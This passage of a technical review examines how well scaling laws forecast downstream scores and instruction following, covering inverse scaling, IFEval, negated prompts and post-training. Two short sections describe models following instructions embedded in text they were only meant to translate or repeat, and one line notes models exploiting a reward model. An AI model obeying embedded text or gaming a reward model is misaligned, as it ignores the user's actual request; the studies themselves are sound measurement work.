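Forecasters can therefore use small models to predict a large one only if all of them were trained on the same mixture of text. A developer who adds instructions and answers to the pretraining data would need to fit the second step again. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, not the share of questions that a model gets right. Their law fitted well even on a science test where one of their Mamba models never scored above chance.

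### Probability on wrong answers

As with the two competing translations in the BLEU example, a larger model can give the right answer to a test question a higher probability than a smaller model does and still choose a wrong answer whose probability has risen more.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters in five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests. They followed the calculation of a score in stages:

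1. Take the log probability of the right answer.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the available answers.
4. Give the model a point if the right answer has the largest share.

At each stage, they calculated the correlation between the result for each question and the compute used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first stage. The second stage did not change the ranking of the models. At the third stage, where the wrong answers enter the calculation, the share fell to about 40%, and it fell further at the fourth. The other tests showed similar patterns.

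The probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rose together as compute increased, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising what an answer should look like. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 is marked correct if three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but incorrect if one of them has 0.6. These variations do not cancel out over many questions, because extra probability on a wrong answer doesn't change the score until that answer becomes more probable than the right one.

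A smoother score can remove an apparent jump, but it helps forecasters less than the 2023 paper seemed to suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score does not restore the predictability lost at the third stage, because it also depends on the wrong answers. The Brier score followed compute more closely than accuracy did, but no more closely than the right answer's share of the probability. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer on each question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate those trends. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* raises an objection to forecasting a task's loss instead of its score. That approach requires a fixed set of answers and does not establish that the loss follows the performance people care about.

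Instructions are likely to be harder than multiple-choice questions in this respect. In the earlier example, where the prompt asks for any colour except blue, a larger model might give "grey" a higher probability than a smaller model does, but give "blue" an even higher one. A longer reply can also go wrong in far more ways than an answer chosen from four options, and a forecaster cannot list them all in advance.

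### Which part of the loss follows a power law

If the order of the possible answers decides the score, a measure based on order might be a better starting point than the loss. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss into parts that separate the two. At each position in a text, they recorded how many tokens the model considered more probable than the one that actually came next. They then grouped the positions by this rank and showed that

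loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

Error-entropy measures how widely the correct token's rank varies, and is low when the correct token nearly always ranks first. Self-alignment measures the mismatch between how often the correct token has each rank and the probability the model typically gives it at that rank. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of those typical probabilities.

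Suppose a model ranks the right token first 70% of the time, second 20% and third 10%, and typically gives it a probability of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 at those ranks. The error-entropy is 0.802 nats, the self-alignment is 0.003 and the confidence is ln 0.9, or −0.105. The loss is therefore 0.802 + 0.003 + 0.105, or 0.910 nats, and error-entropy makes up 88% of it.

Yan and colleagues calculated the three parts for 32 models, spanning five orders of magnitude in size, on Wikipedia, C4 and code from GitHub. Only error-entropy fell steadily as models grew. It made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. They offer this as the reason the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a simple power law predicts.

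The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. A power law fitted error-entropy better than total loss in 10 of 12 comparisons, but usually by a small margin. The margin was large only for the GPT-2 family on GitHub code, where the law explained 93% of the variation in error-entropy and 7% in loss. The researchers also fitted power laws without a floor, although an irreducible loss would produce the same slowdown. Error-entropy must also have a floor, because no model can always rank the right word first when several words are possible.

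Error-entropy is closer than loss to what users see, because a model that always writes its most probable token produces the same text however confident it is. Yan and colleagues tested how well error-entropy follows model size, but not whether it predicts task scores. It also pools every token, so a change in the 0.5% of tokens that depend on an instruction would be almost as hard to detect as in the average loss.

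## Testing whether larger models follow instructions better

Larger models are usually better at following ordinary instructions, such as keeping to a word limit. The evidence is mixed for instructions that conflict with a habit from training, and in several studies from 2022 and 2023 larger models did worse on them. The results disagree partly because a model can fail an instruction by ignoring it or by lacking the skill to carry it out, and many tests score both failures the same way.

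### Instructions that a program can check

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) used only instructions that a simple program can check, because human judges are slow and expensive and language models make mistakes as judges. Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing at least a given number of words, including a keyword, or using no commas. They attached one to three instructions to each request, used a language model to remove contradictory prompts and reword the rest, and then checked every prompt by hand.

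Strict scoring applies the check to the reply exactly as the model wrote it, which can fail a good reply. For example, if the prompt asks for an email that ends with a certain phrase and the model puts that phrase in bold, the formatting marks break the match. Loose scoring also checks seven altered copies of the reply, made by removing the formatting marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and passes the reply if any version passes. However, it wrongly passes an overlong reply if removing a line brings it under the word limit.

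| Model | Single instructions, strict | Single instructions, loose | Whole prompts, strict | Whole prompts, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 85% | 77% | 79% |
| PaLM 2 S | 56% | 59% | 43% | 47% |

A prompt counts as a success only if the reply follows every instruction in it, so the score for whole prompts can jump as models get larger, like a score that requires every token to be right. The score for individual instructions rises more evenly.

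Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing the two models directly because PaLM 2 S is much smaller. The models also differ in training text and post-training, so the gap between their scores does not measure the effect of size. Post-training data alone can change IFEval scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports higher scores after tuning on a full dataset than after tuning on smaller, selected parts of it.

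IFEval has two limits that matter for a forecast. It does not check the quality of the reply, so nonsense without commas passes a ban on commas. Also, a model told to use a certain letter exactly six times may fail because it counts badly, not because it ignored the instruction. IFBench, a newer test, is harder and has 58 kinds of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), but it has the same basic design.

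### Separating knowledge from obedience

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adds simple instructions to multiple-choice questions, such as printing the answer in capitals, printing it backwards or adding one to it. Because the possible answers are known, a program could tell for about 80% of the errors whether the model had chosen the wrong answer or had chosen correctly and then ignored the instruction.

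The table shows two families of instruction-tuned models. The last column is the relative drop that the researchers report, subtracted from 100%.

| Model | Correct when giving only the option's letter | Correct with an added instruction, on average | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 36% | 3% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55% | 24% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 79% | 48% | 60% |
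| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 81% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 47% | 9% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59% | 19% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 79% | 38% | 48% |

The largest Qwen model keeps six times as large a share of its accuracy as the smallest. Size seems to make almost no difference in percentage points, since the largest model loses 30 and the smallest loses 33. The share measures instruction following better, because a model can only print the right answer in capitals if it can find that answer. But the share also partly depends on skill, since printing a word backwards is hard for a model that handles text as tokens.

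### Negated prompts

The first warning that larger models might not follow instructions better came from *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022). The study used nine datasets and added a negated version of each prompt, which asked for an incorrect answer or an unnatural ending. It tested OPT and GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 examples from each dataset. Larger models did better on the ordinary prompts but worse on the negated ones, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size.

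That average has a simple explanation. Suppose a model picks the correct answer to a share *a* of the questions and takes no notice of the negation. It scores *a* on the ordinary prompts and 1 − *a* on the negated ones, so its average is

[a + (1 − a)] / 2 = 50%

whatever the value of *a*. If a larger model raises *a* from 60% to 90%, its score on negated prompts falls from 40% to 10%. Neither model obeys, and the larger one knows more answers. Jang and colleagues also conclude that the models treated the two prompts as the same. Their result is therefore good evidence that size did not teach these models to obey a negation, but it is not evidence that size made them less obedient.

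Post-training did not fix the problem at the time. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early series of models tuned to follow instructions, did slightly better on negated prompts but still got worse with size. Training small OPT models on negated prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered them on ordinary ones, leaving the average near 50%. The best method scored 31.3 percentage points below three 13-year-olds who answered a sample of the questions. The researchers suspect that negated instructions are too rare in pretraining text, but did not test this by changing the text.

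### The Inverse Scaling Prize

A task shows inverse scaling if its score gets worse as models get larger and their loss improves. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all of them third prizes. The organisers tested entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. Some of the models were private, so that contestants could not fit a task to the quirks of one model. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, which rules out wrong answers as the reason the tasks looked hard.

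The researchers propose four causes:

| Suspected cause | Example | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | Answer 3 |
| Training text contains human mistakes | Judge a valid argument: if P then Q, not Q, so not P | Call it invalid |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Choose what a beagle is not: a dog or a pigeon | Choose the dog |
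| Examples in the prompt mislead | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won | Judge it by its outcome |

The first cause bears most directly on instruction following. In a task called Memo Trap, the model must finish a well-known saying with a different last word. For example, the prompt may ask for "Absence makes the heart grow" to end in "heavy", although "fonder" is more likely in ordinary text. Performance declined steadily with scale in most model series. GPT-4 scored below chance and lower than every GPT-3 model.

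In another task, models had to repeat a sentence that contained a mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. The trend was stronger in two series of models that developers had tuned to be helpful or to please human raters. Post-training can therefore strengthen a tendency that conflicts with the instruction, perhaps because raters like correct spelling.

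The beagle question, like the negated prompts, tests whether a model takes account of negation. Small models answered almost at random, while larger ones learned to answer as if the "not" were absent. Beyond roughly 10^22 operations of training compute, many model series scored worse than chance.

These results show that inverse scaling can occur on tasks that people find easy, but not how common it is, because contestants searched for such tasks and the organisers rewarded the strongest cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) cites a BIG-Bench result in which 12 of 204 tasks showed inverse scaling.

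### Model size or training data

The contest plotted scores mainly against compute, which rises with both model size and data. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) separated the effects of size and data using Pythia, a set of eight base models trained on the same text. They tested models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens.

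On Memo Trap, scores fell as models grew and as each model was trained on more text. They fell more steeply during training for larger models. Four other tasks out of twelve followed the same pattern, including one in which the model must break a repeating sequence. None of these models had post-training, so pretraining alone can produce the effect. A developer cannot avoid it by following the 2022 advice to train a smaller model on more text, because the extra text also lowers scores.

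On the sentence-copying task, by contrast, scores mostly rose with size and data, but the 12-billion-parameter model got worse late in its training. A forecaster who tested that model halfway through would have predicted further improvement. Michaelov and Bergen also note that the contest's four causes do not predict which tasks decline during training, which is a reason to treat them as descriptions of past failures rather than a way to forecast new ones.

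### Trends that turn upward

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the 11 winning tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On one task, scores rose throughout as the models grew, and on the other six they fell at first and then rose.

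Wei and colleagues' explanation is the third cause in the table. A small model can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task and reliably gives the wrong answer. A large enough model can tell the two tasks apart. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

The reply gives convincing reason not to extrapolate a downward trend, but it is weaker evidence that size solves the problem. With only four model sizes, an upturn often depends on the largest model alone, and the largest PaLM was often no better than the smallest. Memo Trap is counted among the six tasks with an upturn, but PaLM's score on it rose only slightly at the largest size and remained below chance, while the smallest model had scored above chance. The four tasks on which performance kept declining included the redefined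 symbols and the broken sequence, where the instruction most directly contradicts a habit.

Trends can also turn the other way. On one contest task, described below, models improved up to a certain scale and then got worse.

Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four declining trends flat or U-shaped. When the example also explained its reasoning, performance on four tasks improved steadily with model size. The models therefore already had some of the necessary skill, and their scores without an example understated it. However, most users do not supply solved examples, so a forecast for ordinary use should be based on results from prompts without them.

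### Relabelled answers

If habit keeps models from following instructions, their scores should fall as an instruction moves further from it. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) varied this distance while keeping the task the same. They asked models to sort texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, using labels that were natural ("positive" for a positive review), neutral ("lake" for positive and "river" for negative) or flipped ("negative" for a positive review). They used nine datasets, with 100 examples for each set of labels.

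Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral labels, and the gap between the two nearly closed for the strongest OpenAI models. Size therefore helped with an arbitrary instruction. With flipped labels, the families diverged:

| Family | Sizes tested | Trend with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 80 million to 11 billion parameters | Fell, then rose, but stayed well below chance |
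| OPT-IML | 1.3 billion and 30 billion | Fell, and stayed well below chance |
| Vicuna | 7 billion and 13 billion | Rose |
| OpenAI's GPT series | Six models, up to GPT-4 | Rose |

Even GPT-4 scored 15.7 percentage points lower with flipped labels than with natural ones. When the flipped labels were the datasets' own class names, it did about as well as random guessing.

Differences in post-training may explain the split between families. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML were tuned largely on standard research datasets rewritten as prompts, so their training may have included many examples of similar tasks with the usual labels. OpenAI tuned its models on requests from people, and Vicuna's developers used conversations with ChatGPT. But the families also differ in pretraining, so the results do not establish that post-training is the cause. The trends for Vicuna and OPT-IML are also based on only two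 data points each.

### Translating a question or answering it

The same conflict arises naturally in translation. When asked for a German translation of a text that contains a question, a model should translate the question, although in most other settings it should answer it. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) tested whether models of different sizes keep to the translation when the text could draw them into a different task. They built a new dataset of such texts and tested several model families and language pairs.

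Under some conditions, when the embedded text was in English, larger models were more likely to respond to the text instead of translating it. The researchers call this inverse scaling. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that better translation will prevent this error. The trend did not hold everywhere, so they also cannot assume that a larger model will make the error more often.

Small models may appear to follow an instruction to translate a question because they cannot answer it, so an answer competes less with the translation. As models grow, they get better at both translating and answering, and the result depends on which response becomes more probable, as it does with "heavy" and "fonder".

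An ordinary translation score would barely drop if a model answered questions instead of translating them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences of similar length, ten of which are questions, and a model scores 40 BLEU. If it answered all ten questions, it would lose about 1% of its matching phrases, or roughly 0.4 BLEU. A forecaster could therefore predict BLEU correctly and still miss that the model answers every question it should translate. Such failures are hard to see in the average loss for the same reason. Counting answered questions separately is easy, because the translation of a question is normally a question too.

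The Inverse Scaling Prize task closest to this question asked models to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Small models could not do even the basic task. Models trained with about 10^21 operations could, and they had lower loss on the correct output. With more training compute, loss rose again in every model series because the larger models began to follow the embedded instructions. At large scale, the models with the highest loss came from two series with post-training.

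McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the loss may rise because the models follow instructions better. If so, a model must also be able to distinguish the user's instructions from text it is only meant to work on. The evidence from this task is weaker than that from the others because the score is a loss, which can rise when a model grows more confident in a wrong output it already preferred.

### Reversed instructions in 2026

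*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) avoids the main flaw of the negated-prompt study. Farajidizaji and Raina asked each model to do a task normally and then to reverse it, by choosing a wrong option, naming the opposite sentiment or doubling a numerical answer. Their failure rate is how often a model still gave the normal answer when told to reverse the task, counting only the questions it got right under the normal instruction.

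The test used five Qwen3.5 models, which share an architecture and a post-training recipe. The table shows the average failure rate over three wordings of the instruction.

| Parameters | Reading questions (RACE) | Science questions (ARC Challenge) | Sentiment of financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 80% | 98% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 92% | 94% | 22% |
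| 4 billion | 81% | 36% | 33% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 20% | 57% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |

Size clearly helped, but the improvement was uneven. The smallest model could answer most of the reading questions correctly but almost never gave a wrong answer when asked to, while the largest nearly always gave one. On both sets of multiple-choice questions in the table, the failure rate rose from the first model to the second, so a forecast based only on those two would have been in the wrong direction. On arithmetic, the largest model failed more often than the one before it, although it was much better at the arithmetic itself.

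Wording mattered most at intermediate sizes. For the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news, the failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings. Its average was 57%, so the model must have failed less than 7% of the time with one wording and more than 80% with another. A test with a single wording could have placed this model at either end of the curve.

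The failure rate is an imperfect measure of how well a model follows instructions. In arithmetic, a response that attempts to double the answer but gets the sum wrong does not count as a failure. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 6% of the arithmetic problems normally, so its 22% failure rate depends on about 11 problems.

In 2022, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, ignored requests for an incorrect answer, whereas a model less than a sixth of that size now follows them almost every time. The two studies used different datasets and scoring, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Most of the change must come from something other than the number of parameters, probably better post-training together with more and better training text. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models may also learn more from the same post-training. Testing the base models would help separate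 these effects, but Farajidizaji and Raina tested only tuned ones.

### Habits from post-training

The habits in the earlier studies mostly came from ordinary text. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests for habits that post-training creates. People who write example answers for instruction tuning usually write correct, tidy ones, with lists, paragraphs and commented code. The paper's 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, ask for the opposite. One might ask for ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks, and another for deliberate spelling mistakes. Other language models judged the replies and agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

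OpenAI's o3 did best, with about 76% in both languages. The scores of four Qwen3 models show the effects of size and of reasoning before answering:

| Qwen3 model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, direct answer | 30% | 31% |
| 235 billion, direct answer | 40% | 43% |
| 30 billion, reasoning first | 49% | 62% |
| 235 billion, reasoning first | 54% | 71% |

Larger models did better in every comparison, but reasoning helped more than a nearly eightfold increase in size. However, reasoning made the largest model worse on one group of English questions, where every option was wrong and the model was supposed to point this out. It did so 35% of the time when it answered directly and 6% of the time when it reasoned first.

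Good results on ordinary instructions did not carry over to the new test either. The 235-billion-parameter model that answers directly ranked fifth of 15 on IFEval but last on the new test. Extrapolating IFEval scores therefore predicts compliance only with familiar kinds of request.

*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to the examples used in instruction tuning. This is plausible, but the paper does not compare base models with tuned ones or test the effect of changing the tuning examples. Some habits, such as answering questions correctly, could also come from pretraining.

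### Large models that write too much

Both of those studies used unusual instructions. Hakim looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks by testing 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 questions about mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Larger models did better on 715 questions (48.1%). On 115 questions (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion, by 28.4 percentage points on average. On most of the remaining questions, the two groups differed little.

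Hakim attributes the reversals to large models giving long answers, which lead them to make mistakes. To test this, he gave seven models the 115 questions again and told them to be brief, for example by using fewer than 50 words for a mathematics problem. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the smaller models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The larger models overtook the smaller ones on the mathematics and science questions from two of the five benchmarks, but fell slightly further behind on reading questions.

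The larger models followed the instruction to a considerable extent, since their median reply shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The study is therefore evidence that size can hurt accuracy when the prompt gives no length instruction, not evidence that larger models disobey.

The 7.7% figure should be read with caution, because luck alone can produce questions on which small models lead. If 20 small models and 6 large ones each had an independent 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the small models would still lead by 28 points or more on about 11% of questions. Choosing questions on which large models did badly also makes their scores likely to improve after any change to the prompt. Testing a neutral rewording on the same questions would show how much of the 26-point gain came from brevity. The larger models in the second experiment were also chosen partly for their strong tendency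 to write too much, and Hakim acknowledges that this makes the effect an upper bound.

He suspects that post-training is the cause. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models may be better at learning that preference. He reports that answer length differed more among tuned models than among base models, which fits this explanation, but the experiment changed only the prompt. A direct test would tune models of several sizes on the same examples, once with long answers and once with short ones, and compare how their accuracy changes with size.

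## What training after pretraining adds

Developers measure pretraining loss before post-training, so it cannot reflect anything that post-training changes. These changes can matter more than a hundredfold difference in model size. In 2022, people preferred the replies of a tuned OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a base model with 175 billion.

### Predicting a reply and giving one

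A base model learns to predict how often each possible continuation occurs in a given kind of text. Suppose a user types "Explain inflation to a ten-year-old". On the web, that sentence might appear in a list of homework questions, followed by another question. The table uses invented figures and treats each kind of continuation as a single choice.

| Continuation | Share in real text | Ideal base model | Same model after post-training |
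|---|---|---|---|
| Another homework question | 40% | 40% | 2.5% |
| An explanation for a child | 25% | 25% | 95% |
| Anything else | 35% | 35% | 2.5% |

The base model in the table predicts this text as well as any model could, with a loss of 1.08 nats. But it explains inflation only one time in four, and it would never do so if it always wrote the most likely continuation. Further scaling cannot help with this prompt, because all of the remaining loss is irreducible.

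After post-training, the model nearly always does what the user wants, but its loss on the original web text has risen from 1.08 to 2.78 nats. A scaling-law chart would still show 1.08, because it plots the base model's loss.

Better prediction helps in other ways. A larger model contains more information about inflation and makes better use of clues in the prompt. If the prompt begins with several requests, each followed by its answer, an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a new request, so solved examples often make a base model appear to follow instructions.

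### Instruction tuning and model size

Instruction tuning keeps the objective of predicting the next token but changes the text. The developer usually minimises

tuning loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(yj | x, y1, …, yj−1)

where x is the instruction and y1 to yn are the tokens of a good response. The sum covers only the response, so the model learns what to write after a request and not how to write requests.

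Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google tested whether this carries over to new kinds of task in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, sorted them into 12 types of task, such as translation and reading comprehension, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on every type except the one they wanted to test. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had solved examples in the prompt.

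Instruction tuning raised scores on unseen tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity and left little for new ones. A developer who tested only small models would have concluded that instruction tuning lowers scores on unseen tasks.

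The size at which instruction tuning starts to help depends on the tuning data and the base model, so a forecaster cannot assume that the crossover between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters will hold for other combinations. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022) used about 1,800 tasks and a different set of models, and tuning improved the average score even at 80 million parameters.

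FLAN's scores also reflect both instruction following and task skill, like many of the tests in the previous section. A tuned model may score higher because it now identifies the requested task correctly, even if it is no better at doing it. To test whether the written instructions mattered, the researchers tuned a model on the same tasks without instructions. That model averaged about 37 on unseen tasks, compared with 55 for FLAN.

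### Training on human preferences

OpenAI went further with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3 and trained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to roughly 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. The researchers tuned GPT-3 on these examples.
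2. The contractors ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each response a score.
3. The tuned model wrote responses to other prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more probable.

The reward model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first response:

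P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. In the third step, training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln [ p(y | x) / p0(y | x) ]

where p0 is the probability that the model from step 1 gave the response. The second term penalises responses that the earlier model would have found unlikely, because a model that strays too far can find text that scores well with the reward model and badly with people.

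These training steps do not resemble predicting web text, and they used little compute. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 PF-days. For the largest model, the first step took 4.9 PF-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining compute.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The 2020 law for model size alone predicts a loss of 2.33 nats for a base model with 1.3 billion parameters and 1.60 nats for one with 175 billion, so ranking the two by predicted pretraining loss would have put the less preferred model first.

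Among models with the same post-training, the contractors still preferred the larger ones. One reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model writes, and a stronger base model writes more responses worth rewarding. If a base model follows an instruction in one of every five attempts, training will soon produce a response to reward. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, training may never produce one.

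Preference is also broader than instruction following, since people may like a reply for its tone or accuracy. The contractors recorded instruction following separately and found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. It still performed poorly on prompts with several constraints and on length limits counted in sentences.

Despite these gains, reinforcement learning lowered scores on several standard tests, including translation from French into English. Mixing pretraining text into the third step reversed most of the drop. A developer who forecast translation quality from the base model would not have predicted the drop or its remedy.

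### Tuning loss and the quality of replies

Like pretraining loss, the loss on example responses can be a poor guide to instruction following, even though it measures prediction of good answers to real instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that this loss, measured on held-out responses, began to rise after one pass through the tuning data. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving.

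In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. As training went on, perplexity on held-out responses rose while the quality of the model's own responses improved, so the researchers chose the final checkpoint by reading answers to 50 development prompts.

Neither study tested why this happens, but an invented example shows how it could happen. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and all other answers are bad. Human writers choose A half the time and B the other half.

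| | Early in tuning | Later in tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Probability of B | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a bad answer | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average loss on human answers | 1.05 nats | 1.55 nats |

The later model gives a bad answer one time in twenty instead of nearly one time in three. Its loss is higher because it mostly answers A, while half of the human writers chose B. The same mechanism can make loss and BLEU diverge in translation, but here the user benefits.

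LIMA proposes that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with a user. Its model was tuned on only a thousand examples, and in a human comparison on 300 prompts, its answers were rated at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The small number of examples fits the proposal, but people preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57%. The model was also inconsistent at first when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, and adding six examples with formatting requirements helped. Tuning therefore affected whether the model used a skill it had acquired in pretraining, although LIMA's result is sometimes taken to mean that pretraining accounts for nearly all of a model's performance.

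Later work supports choosing tuning examples carefully. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tuned on a selected 10% of a dataset beat versions tuned on all of it. With one of the paper's two datasets, a judge model preferred the 10% version more often than the full version, by a margin of 21.5% of prompts for Llama and 26.1% for Mistral. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, however, Llama scored slightly higher after tuning on the full data.

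The same study gives another reason to be wary of perplexity. It calculates how much the instruction helps a model predict the response, as

difficulty = perplexity with the instruction / perplexity without it

A ratio close to 1 means that the instruction hardly helped. The hardest examples were little or no more likely than randomly chosen ones to be among the most helpful when placed in a prompt. The hardest tenth shared 10% to 14% of its members with the most helpful tenth, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

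### More pretraining and worse tuned models

So far, the loss of the base model has only partly predicted how well the tuned model performs. A base model with lower loss can also perform worse after tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of a public model, OLMo-1B, from different points in its pretraining and gave each the same instruction tuning. They searched for the best learning rate for each copy and averaged the results of three tuning runs.

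The base model improved throughout pretraining on every benchmark in the study, but the tuned model did not. After tuning on a dataset of human preferences, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions than the model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed at about the level it would have reached with 1.5 trillion tokens.

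The researchers call their explanation progressive sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more a change of a given size damages what it has learned. At first, the base model improves faster than this damage grows, but later the damage grows faster. The invented figures below show how the two combine.

| Pretraining tokens | Loss of the base model | Increase caused by tuning | Loss after tuning |
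|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.30 | 0.02 | 3.32 |
| 20 billion | 3.20 | 0.05 | 3.25 |
| 40 billion | 3.12 | 0.11 | 3.23 |
| 80 billion | 3.06 | 0.22 | 3.28 |

A scaling law fitted to the second column would be accurate, but a developer using it would choose the last row instead of the third, which gives the better model after tuning.

Springer and colleagues found this pattern in small models that they trained themselves, with 15 million to 90 million parameters and 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. In one experiment they added random noise to the parameters, and in another they fine-tuned the models on mathematics, code and other tasks. In both cases, the base model's perplexity fell with more pretraining, but the altered model's perplexity eventually rose. When the changes to the parameters were larger, the rise began after fewer pretraining tokens.

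The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later ones had trained both for longer and at a lower rate. Either difference could have made them harder to tune. In the small controlled experiments, every model finished its own complete schedule, which rules out the falling learning rate as the explanation, but only for far smaller models.

The strongest evidence against a general rule is the paper's own finding that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may not decline this way, or this one may not have been trained for long enough. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter and the larger model on only about 430. If the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has shown, it would begin at about 17 trillion tokens in the larger model,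 compared with about 2.5 trillion in OLMo-1B.

A developer can also limit the damage by tuning more gently, though the model then learns less from the tuning data. The study covers instruction tuning and image training, but not reinforcement learning. I doubt a 3% drop would change the outcome of many projects, but developers often train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. Anyone forecasting how such a model will behave should tune several of its checkpoints before assuming the last one is best.

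### Equal losses and unequal scores

In December 2026, Kaplan compared pretraining loss with the capabilities of finished models, using data from Anthropic and OpenAI. He measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from an account of his article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

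| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
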